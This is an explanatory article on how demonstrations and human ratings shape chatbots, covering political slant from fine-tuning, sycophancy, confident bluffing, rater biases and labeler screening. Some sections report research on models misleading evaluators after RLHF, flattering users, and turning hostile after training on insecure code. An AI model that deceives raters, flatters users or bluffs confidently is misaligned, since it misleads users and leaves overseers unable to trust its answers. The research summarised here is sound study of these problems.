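It is more plausible that a model could pick up a political leaning by accident if training on one subject affects its answers on others. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024) reported this effect in GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B, using about 6,000 partisan instructions on six topics. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, found the same effect with far fewer examples. They took 200 questions about economics and produced right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to each. The answers were dry and factually defensible, and they stayed on economics. They then fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers and asked each copy about other subjects.

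The right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, and the left-leaning ones moved it to the left. Models trained on right-leaning answers even chose more often to turn right at a fork in the road. When the researchers asked open questions that invited an opinion of a social group, 28% of the right-trained model's answers were extreme, compared with none of the original model's. The balanced set also moved the model slightly to the right, so a developer who commissions balanced answers may still shift a model, depending on where it started.

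Answers on a subject that isn't openly political also shifted the model's politics. Training GPT-4.1 on fifty answers to workplace questions, written in the style of a human-resources consultant who stresses systemic causes, moved it left about 90% as much as training it on the left-leaning economics answers did.

Several things limit how far this applies to a commercial chatbot. Models wrote the training answers, a model judged most of the results, and the effect was smaller on Gemma 3, an open model from Google. A multiple-choice test that needed no judge did give the same pattern. Developers also train on many subjects at once. When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the leftward shift fell by about half, and the rightward shift remained significant in only two of ten categories. In a large, varied set of demonstrations, a slant in one small part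 would probably have less effect than it did here, but the other data would not dilute a slant that ran through most of the set in this way.

Developers may find it hard to stop a lesson from spreading beyond the subject it was taught on. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) compared how often fine-tuned models showed a behaviour within the training subject and outside it. Plotted against each other after a standard transformation, the two rates fell close to a straight line, which was much the same for Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. Training more gently or for less time reduced the spread, but mainly by weakening the intended lesson. For unsafe behaviour, models still learned the lesson when only the later layers of the network were changed, and it spread less.

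### Whether demonstrations change only style

Based on LIMA, Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. They called this the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. If this is right, labelers mainly teach the model how to present what it already knows, and their opinions should matter little.

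The part about knowledge and ability fits the other experiments fairly well. PALMS changed GPT-3's scores on most standard tests by no more than one percentage point. Apart from one model trained on false answers, Graham and colleagues' models stayed within a point of the original on a test of school mathematics, even when their political leanings had shifted.

But demonstrations can change more than the format of a model's answers. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained only code with a hidden security flaw. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect,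 and neither did fine-tuning on the same flawed code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. Because the format and the code were the same in that last case, Betley and colleagues suggested that the intention implied by the answers made the difference. The model had apparently learned what sort of assistant would hide a flaw in a user's program.

A labeler's tone can also affect what a model will agree with, even if every sentence is true. Graham and colleagues rewrote 100 accurate answers about food safety in the voice of a wellness magazine, without changing the content. A model trained on the rewritten answers became less likely to challenge dangerous delusions, with its score for pushing back falling from 0.74 to 0.58. By contrast, rewriting the slanted economics answers in the usual tone of a chatbot weakened their political effect.

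Solaiman and Dennison speculated that their model was extrapolating from text in GPT-3's pretraining data that already expressed the desired views. They thought this data was broad enough to support nearly any position. If so, a demonstration only has to make the model more likely to express one of the many views it already learned in pretraining, which would explain why 80 examples could be enough.

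### Facts the model does not have

The same reasoning suggests a danger in demonstrations that are too well researched. Suppose a prompt asks when a small town's library opened, and a labeler looks it up and writes "It opened in 1931". If the base model has no information about the library, it might give "1931" a probability of 0.01, which adds 4.61 to the loss. That is probably far more than any other word in the sentence adds, so a large part of the training on this example goes into making the model produce a date it had no basis for.

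The model may memorise the date, but it can also learn to answer any question about a library with a confident year. Asked about another library, it produces another year. The training text doesn't show the labeler's search, so the model learned to give the date without the step that made it correct. Conversely, a labeler who writes "I don't know" when the model could have answered correctly teaches it to withhold facts. Labelers cannot easily avoid either error, because they don't know which questions the model can answer correctly.

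InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers on certain tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This is weak evidence against the argument, because these were tasks such as summarizing, where the prompt contains all the necessary facts, and InstructGPT had also gone through reinforcement learning. LIMA supports the premise that a model gets its knowledge from pretraining, but doesn't show that unfamiliar facts lead to invention. To isolate the effect, researchers need two sets of demonstrations that differ only in whether the base model already had the facts.

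Having the labeler rewrite a model's draft may reduce the problem, since the facts come from the model. The labeler then also has to notice any facts the model invented.

### When volunteers write the answers

OpenAssistant, a project of the non-profit LAION, asked volunteers to write its demonstrations. LAION's undated *Guidelines* told them to present only information that credible sources had verified. It also told them not to supply facts the assistant could not have, such as the current weather, which guards against one form of the library problem. The *Guidelines* prohibited pasting in unedited text from ChatGPT, which would have brought OpenAI's choices into the data.

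These rules would have kept most of the volunteers' differences of opinion out of their answers to the question about meat, although volunteers might hold a wider range of opinions than 40 contractors working for one company. If a user asked for the assistant's opinion, the volunteer had to give at least two common viewpoints and present none of them as the assistant's own. If the user insisted, the answer had to explain that the assistant has no personal opinions by default. Volunteers also could not rank answers based on their personal beliefs. A vegan and a farmer who followed these instructions would write much the same kind of answer, a lot like the one that OpenAI's and Anthropic's specifications now call for.

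LAION let volunteers challenge the rules by rating each guideline in a survey or proposing a change on GitHub, a site where programmers share and edit code. That gave them more say than InstructGPT's contractors had, although people who volunteer for an AI project and know how to use GitHub are not representative of the public. The rules also left each volunteer with the important decision of which viewpoints counted as common. For example, people's views about eating meat may rest on animal suffering, religion, health, climate or tradition, and the volunteer had to decide which of these views to treat as common.

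## Comparing and rating answers, and what raters reward

A rater judges answers that are already written, so they don't have to decide which views on eating meat are common or put them into words. This makes rating quicker than writing a demonstration, but people's habits are harder to see in the resulting training data. For example, someone who would never write a flattering answer may still prefer one when rating.

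### A rating task at OpenAI

Hundreds of contractors rate ChatGPT's answers in an OpenAI operation called Project Lily. Cox (2026) described it in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, published by the news site 404 Media in September 2026, using leaked instruction guides, internal Slack channels and real prompts. OpenAI's replies to him were mostly about privacy. It said software tries to remove personal details before contractors see a conversation, and acknowledged that some get through. Like xAI's leaked documents, the guides show what the company asks for, but not what a model learns from the scores.

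A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads a real user's prompt, sometimes with a summary of what that person has used ChatGPT for. The contractor summarises what the user wants and critiques a set of answers. The Italian news site Punto Informatico adds that the contractor sees four answers and must identify at least three things that fit, or fail to fit, the behaviour OpenAI wants. The contractor scores each answer from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve) and justifies the choice in writing. Contractors are expected to pay extra attention to medical, legal and financial answers that cite no sources.

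According to one of the guides Cox saw, an excellent answer shows an understanding of the user's intent, is helpful and accurate, and is "clear, natural and appropriately warm" in style. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* reports that contractors also check for flattery, a patronising tone, too many emojis and "AI-speak". ChatGPT is allowed to write "I found some information", but not "as a chef, I like to", because it has never cooked. One contractor called the work "very rote" and complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves.

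Suppose a user writes that they gave up meat last year, that their brother now calls them self-righteous, and asks whether it is wrong to eat meat. ChatGPT produces four answers:

- Answer A calls the decision incredibly brave, agrees that eating meat is wrong and adds three emojis.
- Answer B begins "I know what that's like" and describes arguments at family dinners.
- Answer C gives the main arguments on both sides and suggests a way to talk to the brother.
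- Answer D does the same as C, but states confidently that livestock produce half of the world's greenhouse gases, which is far too high.

Under the Lily guide, A should lose points for flattery and emojis, and B for claiming a human experience. The scores for C and D depend partly on how the contractor summarizes what the user wants. A contractor who writes "wants to know if meat is wrong" may find the advice about the brother irrelevant, while one who writes "wants to stop fighting with their brother" may think it the best part. D's score also depends on whether the contractor notices the false figure. If the contractor misses it, D might even beat C, since a statistic makes an answer look well informed. Tom's Hardware reports that Lily does not grade accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, and infers that OpenAI probably has other teams for that.

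### What each format keeps and loses

In the simplest format, the rater sees two answers and picks the better one. This avoids disagreements about what a score means, but it discards nearly everything else the rater thought. If our contractor saw only A and B and had to choose, the data would record the preferred answer but not that both had broken the guide.

A ranking of k answers contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so InstructGPT's longest rankings, of nine answers, contain 36. The pairs aren't all independent, because if a labeler puts C above B and B above A, the comparison between C and A adds nothing. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a full ranking holds about as much information as 18 or 19 independent choices between two answers, roughly half of 36. A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the answers are in quality or how good they are overall, since the order C, D, B, A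 could describe four excellent answers or four terrible ones.

Scores from 1 to 7 show how far apart the answers are. If C and D get 6, B gets 3 and A gets 2, OpenAI can see that C and D were good and tied, and that A and B were poor. It can also turn the scores into pairs later, but it couldn't recover scores from pairs. However, raters use scales differently, so a strict person's 5 may mean the same as a lenient person's 6. *Bridging the Gap*, a 2023 survey of research on human feedback, warns that people who see a text in isolation may overrate it because they don't think of better alternatives. Lily's contractors see four answers together and score each one, which should help with this but gives them a lot to read.

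*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends giving raters an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, with no penalty for using it, because a forced rating may not reflect any preference. Lambert's eight-point scale had no midpoint, which pushed raters to favor one answer even when they were unsure. The 2026 paper also notes that hurried raters tend to fall back on superficial features.

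A rubric divides quality into separate questions, such as whether an answer is relevant, repeats itself or gets a fact wrong. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested what a single score leaves out. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 answers for ten kinds of error, marking each as present or absent. Another group gave the same answers an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information in the user's request lowered it much less, so a developer who collected only overall scores would learn relatively little about either.

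But people find it hard to judge one quality at a time. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer that the same model had written to a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no less true, yet workers marked them as having more factual errors. The researchers suspected that workers' first impressions influenced the rest of their ratings. The people who write a rubric can also influence overall judgements that raters think of as entirely their own. When workers checked for the ten errors before giving an overall score, their scores depended more on those errors than did the scores of people who had never seen the list.

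### Length and a confident tone

A model that declines to take a side on eating meat because its developer told raters to prefer balanced answers is behaving as the developer intended. But if a model bluffs because raters gave confident answers high scores, it is doing something its developer didn't want, and probably something the raters would say they didn't want either. Such effects make a chatbot worse without making it express the opinions of the team that built it.

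Hosking and colleagues found that people gave longer answers higher scores, until the answers became repetitive. This is often reasonable, because a longer answer can contain more of what the user needs. But a reward model may learn to score length itself highly, and a chatbot can then raise its score with sentences that add nothing. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots, mentions that an answer's style, its opening words and how quickly it appears can also influence public votes.

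A confident tone does more damage, because it can hide errors from the people who are supposed to catch them. Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers checked the answers for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller set themselves. These are the shares of answers in which each group found factual errors, leaving out answers that refused the request:

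| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers had the order backwards and found the most errors in the cautious answers. Those answers actually had the fewest, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. In the confident answers, crowdworkers found less than a tenth as many errors as the researchers did. The instructions told them to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. But Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for each pair of answers, and the median worker earned over £13 an hour, so a typical worker must have spent less than three minutes checking two answers for several kinds of error. The researchers knew what they were testing for and acknowledged that their own labels were not strictly unbiased, but only a very large bias would produce a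 gap of this size.

Hosking and colleagues found that answers people rated as more assertive also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Assertiveness may have raised the scores, or good answers may simply sound more assertive. They also found that Llama 2, a Meta model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of quality, which they called preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive. That claim is better treated as a hypothesis, because the two models differed in other ways and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

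*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tests more directly whether training makes errors harder to catch. In a study that took 150 hours of human work, people judged a model's answers before and after RLHF, and the researchers checked those judgements against known correct answers. After training, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers as correct rose by 24% on a question-answering test and by 18% on programming problems. Earlier work had used rewards designed to be easy to exploit, but this study used ordinary training methods and did not set out to make the model deceptive. When raters cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, such as Answer D with its invented statistic, they reward both, and the model can improve its score by becoming more convincing.

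### Agreement with the user

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it tends to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found this tendency in five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). The chatbots praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

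To see whether human ratings could have caused this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from the data that Anthropic's crowdworkers had produced for its early chatbot. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts the rater's choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃

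Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α measures how much raters cared about that feature. If the answers differ in only one feature and its α is 0.24, the formula gives a 56% chance that raters choose the answer with more of it, which was about the largest effect of any single feature. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest, and raters also rewarded truthfulness. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices that were not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

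In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and asked crowdworkers to choose between an answer that agreed with the misconception and one that explained why it was wrong. To make each agreeing answer unusually persuasive, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one a reward model scored highest. The workers, who could not look anything up, usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They did not hold these beliefs, so when they chose the wrong answer it was because it was persuasive, not because it flattered them, much as Hosking's workers overlooked errors in confident answers.

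The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 had similar weaknesses. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored an answer that agreed with the misconception above a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. Across all 266 misconceptions, it scored the agreeing answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time, though it may have been rewarding the agreeing answer for being fuller as much as for agreeing.

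Agreeing with a user is sometimes right, as when the user correctly says that Paris is the capital of France. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separated valid claims from invalid ones in three sets of human ratings. One was the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues had used. Another came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote between models, and the third, Community Alignment, came from annotators in five countries. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user. In earlier tests, it had matched human judgements about 92% of the time. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one.

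| Source of ratings | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three sets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded agreement much more when the user was right about a fact than when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. This weakens the simple explanation that raters teach chatbots to flatter because people like agreement. The ratings may still contribute to flattery, because, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, a model trained on many examples of deserved agreement may learn that agreement in general earns a reward.

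Chatbot Arena's voters, by contrast, rewarded agreement most when a moral or personal claim was invalid. This may be because many of them were judging answers about their own lives. Someone who asks whether they were right to stop speaking to their brother has a stake in the answer that a contractor does not. Anthropic had asked its crowdworkers to choose as if they had written the request, but they would only have been imagining the quarrel. The prompts and models also differed between the datasets, so the comparison cannot establish the reason for the difference.

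This difference between users and contractors matters for the best-known case of sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025, according to The AI Downside's *Why AI Agrees With You* (2026). TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that the company acknowledged the model had become "overly flattering or agreeable" and says it has since fixed the problem. The model's behaviour alone doesn't show that contractors had rewarded flattery, because a developer can also train on reactions from the public, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks under an answer. Those clicks come from the people the chatbot has just praised, who have no guide telling them to mark praise down.

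Users may be poor judges of flattery. In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Myra Cheng and her colleagues had more than 2,400 people chat with sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reported that participants found the sycophantic ones more trustworthy and became less willing to apologise to people they were in conflict with. A company that trained mainly on users' reactions could therefore end up with a sycophantic chatbot even if every contractor disliked flattery. OpenAI is trying to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, partly through the work of contractors in Project Lily.

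### Familiar phrasing

Raters also tend to prefer text to which a base model assigns a high probability, even when two answers are equally correct. Zhang and colleagues described this "typicality bias" in 2025. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) explains that a better reward model would not remove the bias, because a model that captured people's preferences perfectly would also capture their preference for conventional answers.

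Even a slight preference for familiar answers can make a chatbot repetitive. Suppose a model has two equally good jokes about coffee and tells the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. If raters add a small bonus that grows with the logarithm of a joke's probability, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, carried to its optimum, raises both probabilities to the same power and rescales them to add up to 100%. With a power of 2, the model tells the first joke 69% of the time, and with a power of 5, 88%. The power is larger when raters care more about familiarity or when the KL penalty is weaker.

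Researchers disagree about how much of the sameness comes from the ratings. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research by Liu that attributes it to the training method. Liu found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety, while direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, reduced it. For between 40% and 79% of the questions in a factual test called TruthfulQA, the DPO-trained model's answers to the same question all meant much the same thing. But a factual question should usually get the same answer every time. Both explanations could also be true, since the training method could exaggerate a bias already in the ratings.

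For a question like the one about meat, typicality bias would favour the most common way of writing about the subject in the pretraining text, making the answer sound less like any particular labeler. The result would still not be an average of what people think, because an average would leave some room for unusual views.

### Correcting the ratings

The easiest remedy is to tell raters what to ignore, as OpenAI does in the Lily guide. It is hard to tell how well this works. Anthropic's crowdworkers continued to prefer answers with broken web links after the company had told them that lying isn't helpful. TechRadar's writer tried five informal tests on a recent version of ChatGPT, which pushed back more than its reputation suggested. It replied "I agree with part of that" when told that social media had made people happier, and "Broadly, yes" when told that social media had made them lonelier.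 Five tests cannot show how common this is, or whether contractors' ratings contributed to the improvement.

Better raters should help with errors that a careful person can catch. Hosking and colleagues suggest training a selected group and tying their pay to accuracy, or combining several people's judgements. Sharma and colleagues collected five judgements on each misconception, but people were still less reliable on the harder ones. If most raters cannot see what is wrong with an answer, a majority vote repeats the mistake. Sharma and colleagues therefore argue for giving raters help, and *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* also calls for more research on assisting the people who evaluate models.

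Developers can also correct the reward model after collecting the ratings. Sharma and colleagues tried this with the Claude 2 reward model by adding a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. They used the reward model with and without this exchange to choose the best of 4,096 answers from a chatbot they had prompted to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model without the exchange chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A perfect judge of truth would have done so about 25% of the time, presumably because the chatbot sometimes gave no truthful answers. Across the misconceptions, adding the exchange improved the choices somewhat, but they were still much worse than the perfect judge's.

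Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative groups of raters and rebalancing the comparisons before training so that they do not reward agreement when the user should be corrected. To rebalance the data, someone must first decide which of the users' claims are valid. This is easy for a claim about the capital of France, but judging a claim that a brother was being selfish gives the developer another opportunity to impose an opinion, either its own or that of the model it uses to sort the claims.

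Models that act as judges share several of these biases, so replacing human raters with a model does not avoid them. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) lists preferences for longer answers, for familiar text and for the judge's own writing. Length-controlled scoring tries to remove the advantage an answer gets from being longer. No such correction is available for confidence, because a well-founded answer ought to sound more confident than a guess.

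The wording of a model judge's rubric can also introduce sycophancy by itself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, and found pleasant ones such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then trained a small Llama model with rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 training steps, models trained with the emphasised versions agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often. Values picked at random had effects in both directions. The effect was modest, and it came from one small model and values chosen because they were likely to produce it. Still, OpenAI's guide asks for answers that are warm but free of flattery, and a human or model judge could easily reward warmth too much.

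Sameness is easier to work around than sycophancy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes verbalized sampling, a technique that needs no further training. The user asks the model for five jokes about coffee instead of one, with a probability for each, and software picks one according to those probabilities. This can recover some of the variety that training has suppressed, but only for people who know to ask this way.

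Some agreement also arises after training, when a chatbot receives information about the user. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. Lily's contractors sometimes see a summary of the user's past conversations, so their ratings could teach ChatGPT to avoid inappropriate agreement when it has such information. Their ratings could also make the problem worse if, for example, a contractor reads that the user is a committed vegan and decides that agreeing with them is good service.

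## How labelers are chosen and their accuracy checked

Whether a Project Lily contractor rewards ChatGPT for agreeing with a committed vegan depends partly on who the contractor is and partly on what happens when someone else thinks a rating is wrong. Developers need to catch bad ratings because paid labelers can be careless or dishonest. But most checks compare a labeler's ratings with other people's, often those of the developer's own staff, so they can also remove a careful labeler who happens to disagree.

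### Who does the work

Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT's labelers as mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Only 19 of the roughly 40 labelers answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Of those, 22% were Filipino (about four people), 22% were Bangladeshi (about four) and 17% were American (about three). Three quarters of the respondents were under 35. Anthropic's early chatbot relied mostly on an even smaller group of about 20 prolific crowdworkers.

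Recent projects have used many more annotators. The chip maker NVIDIA used about 200, all based in the United States, for *HelpSteer* (2023), an open set of rated answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions worked on a successor with over 40,000 comparisons. These annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions, software engineering experience to judge code, and fluency to judge answers in other languages.

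The annotators' distribution across the 77 countries varied by type of question. For general questions, which required no special qualification, 85% of the annotators were in the United States, Britain or Canada. For code, about a quarter were in the United States, a fifth in India and 15% in Egypt.

Vendors recruit many labelers. Mercor, which supplies contractors to OpenAI, says it hires experts for their "expertise and judgement". OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document described in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). A chemistry degree helps a labeler notice false claims about chemistry, but it gives them no special authority on whether eating meat is wrong. A group of graduates may also represent the public less well than an unselected group.

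Outsiders often know little about who did the rating. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found that Meta's report on its Llama 2 model gave neither the number of annotators nor any demographic information, and that Meta's later reports did not add any.

### From a screening test to removal

OpenAI wanted labelers who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, but for legal reasons it could not hire people by demographic criteria. It used a four-part screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including political or judgemental content. They also ranked answers to customers' prompts by overall quality. The researchers measured how often these flags and rankings matched their own. Candidates then answered a few delicate prompts, and the researchers scored their answers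 from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The researchers set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the first two parts and a score of 6 on the third, then used their own judgment to make the final choice. A candidate could flag text that might upset people without sharing the researchers' opinions, but one who read every answer carefully could still fail the ranking part by having a different idea of quality. Some researchers might also have struggled to reach 75% against a colleague's rankings. In earlier research on summaries, a different task that Ouyang and colleagues cite for comparison, researchers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

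Meta tested Llama 2's labelers on grammar, reading comprehension and writing, and on whether their judgements matched its guidelines for quality and sensitive topics. *Decoding Alignment* notes that these tests applied to people who worked on demonstrations, and that Meta did not say whether the people who compared answers also took them.

During labeling, a developer or vendor can mix in items that have a gold answer, a judgement it chose in advance. It might pair the balanced Answer C about meat with Answer D, which adds a false figure for greenhouse gases, and make C the gold answer. A labeler who prefers D has probably missed the error. A simpler test is the attention check, which might instruct labelers to select a particular option and shows only whether they are reading.

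Attention checks do not ensure that raters agree. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 workers recruited through the study platform Prolific rated 900 chatbot answers in a study that included attention checks. Agreement between one worker's scores and the average of the others' was only 0.32 on Krippendorff's alpha, the measure DeepMind used for Sparrow's raters.

In duplicate labeling, the developer gives the same item to several people and compares their answers, so no gold answer is needed. OpenAI mostly did not use this method for InstructGPT. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgements on every pair of answers, on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), each with a written reason of 10 to 50 words. They then kept the three judgements closest together and averaged them. If five people rate a pair −3, −2, −2, 1 and 3, this method drops the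 last two ratings and records −2, the rounded average of the other three.

Wang and colleagues discarded a pair when even its three closest judgements were more than two points apart, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that the annotators had missed something important. The rule treats both cases alike, although subjective disagreement would be worth studying and an oversight would be a reason to correct the annotator who made it.

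Some vendors add a second level of review. Scale AI, which managed the annotators for *HelpSteer*, had people review each annotation at least twice, in addition to automated checks. OpenAI's projects also use contractors who review the work of other contractors. Reviewers can catch errors that labelers miss, but review also gives labelers a reason to guess what the reviewer would prefer.

When a labeler's work fails these checks, a developer can retrain them, discard their ratings or remove them from the project. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), which is mainly about what role labelers' judgements should play, lists removal for "too many unexpected responses" among the choices developers face. It adds that developers' technical reports often explain such choices only in part, or not at all. An unexpected response can come from carelessness or from a view the developer did not anticipate.

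### What an agreement figure means

Two labelers who toss coins to choose between two answers will agree half the time, so researchers often correct for chance. The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two labelers choose one answer from each pair, each picks the first answer half the time, and they agree on 73% of pairs. They would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is 0.23 / 0.50, or 0.46, which means they achieved a little under half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

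Suppose two labelers each mark 10% of answers as harmful and the rest as harmless. By chance, they would both choose "harmless" for 81% of answers and "harmful" for 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 85%, their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only 0.03 / 0.18, or 0.17. Researchers commonly treat a kappa of 0.6 to 0.8 as sufficient. Of 200 answers, each labeler would flag 20 as harmful, but only five would be the same. A company could truthfully report 85% agreement even though its labelers had mostly flagged different answers.

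The table shows some published agreement rates. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compared asking crowdworkers for a single overall preference with asking them about helpfulness and safety separately. The last column is calculated assuming chance agreement of 50%, which is only approximate, particularly for InstructGPT, whose labelers could record ties.

| Data | Whose judgements | Agreement | Approximate kappa |
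|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Labelers who produced training data | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT | Held-out labelers | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Crowdworkers and researchers | about 63% | 0.26 |
| Safe RLHF, overall preference | Crowdworkers | 61.7% | 0.23 |
| Safe RLHF, helpfulness only | Crowdworkers | 69.0% | 0.38 |
| Safe RLHF, safety only | Crowdworkers | 66.5% | 0.33 |

Separating the questions made crowdworkers agree more with each other and with the researchers. Specific rules had a similar effect on the people who judged Sparrow.

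InstructGPT's held-out labelers came from the same vendors as the other labelers but took no screening test and produced no training data. They agreed with each other more often than the screened labelers did. Screening may still have selected people who were better at handling delicate content, but it does not appear to have made the team more uniform.

OpenAI used the held-out labelers to test whether InstructGPT pleased only the people who had trained it. A model has an advantage when the people rating it resemble those who trained it. For example, Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred its chatbot's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, but Bai and colleagues warned that this did not necessarily reflect performance on real tasks. The held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original team, which is good evidence that the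 improvement did not just reflect that team's preferences.

But GPT-3 often failed to answer the request at all, so many of those comparisons were probably easy. Contested questions were also rare. Labelers marked 7.7% of the prompts used to train the reward model as asking for opinionated content, and 1.1% as asking for a moral judgement. The overall agreement rate of 73% is therefore very weak evidence of how often people agreed on such prompts.

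Wang and colleagues report much higher agreement, 0.89 on a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. They attribute it to recruiting strictly, removing weak annotators, and filtering out outlying ratings and disputed pairs. Filtering can raise agreement even when ratings are random. If five people each toss a coin to choose between two answers, at least three will choose the same one, so keeping the three that agree most always gives perfect agreement. The effect on the real data was smaller because there were six possible ratings and sometimes only three annotators. Still, the 0.89 covers only the ratings kept after filtering, and the original agreement must have been lower.

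The vendor may influence ratings too. Wang and colleagues noticed that Scale AI's annotators tended to call one answer clearly better, while Translated's annotators, who handled questions in other languages, more often called one slightly better. Scale AI might train its annotators, deliberately or not, to give strong judgements. Easier questions in the multilingual set could also explain the difference.

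### When no fact settles the answer

Accuracy has a clear meaning when one of the answers being compared contains a false figure. But *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that preferences often have no correct label. In those cases, a developer that wants a gold answer to check labelers against must supply one, so the check measures labelers' agreement with the developer.

Suppose a team writes a test with 20 gold items. Twelve have a clear answer, and eight are contested, such as whether a balanced answer about meat is better than one that takes a side. Ana shares the team's views on the contested items, and Ben holds the opposite views. They are equally careful, and each accidentally marks the answer they didn't intend one time in ten, so when Ben does this on a contested item, he gives the answer the team wanted.

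| Average number that match the gold answer | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 12 clear items | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| 8 contested items | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Total | 18.0 (90%) | 11.6 (58%) |

With a bar of 75%, Ana would pass about 99% of the time and Ben about 1%. The company would record that it had kept an accurate labeler and rejected an inaccurate one. If it kept hiring this way, its labelers would agree with each other more and more, and the team might take their agreement as a sign that its gold answers had been right.

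Ben is better off if the labeling instructions tell him what the team wants. If he followed OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, he would choose the balanced answer about meat whatever his own view. The test would then show whether he can follow a rule, which is reasonable for an employer to check. Ben could keep his job, but the data would not include his opinion whether he stayed or not.

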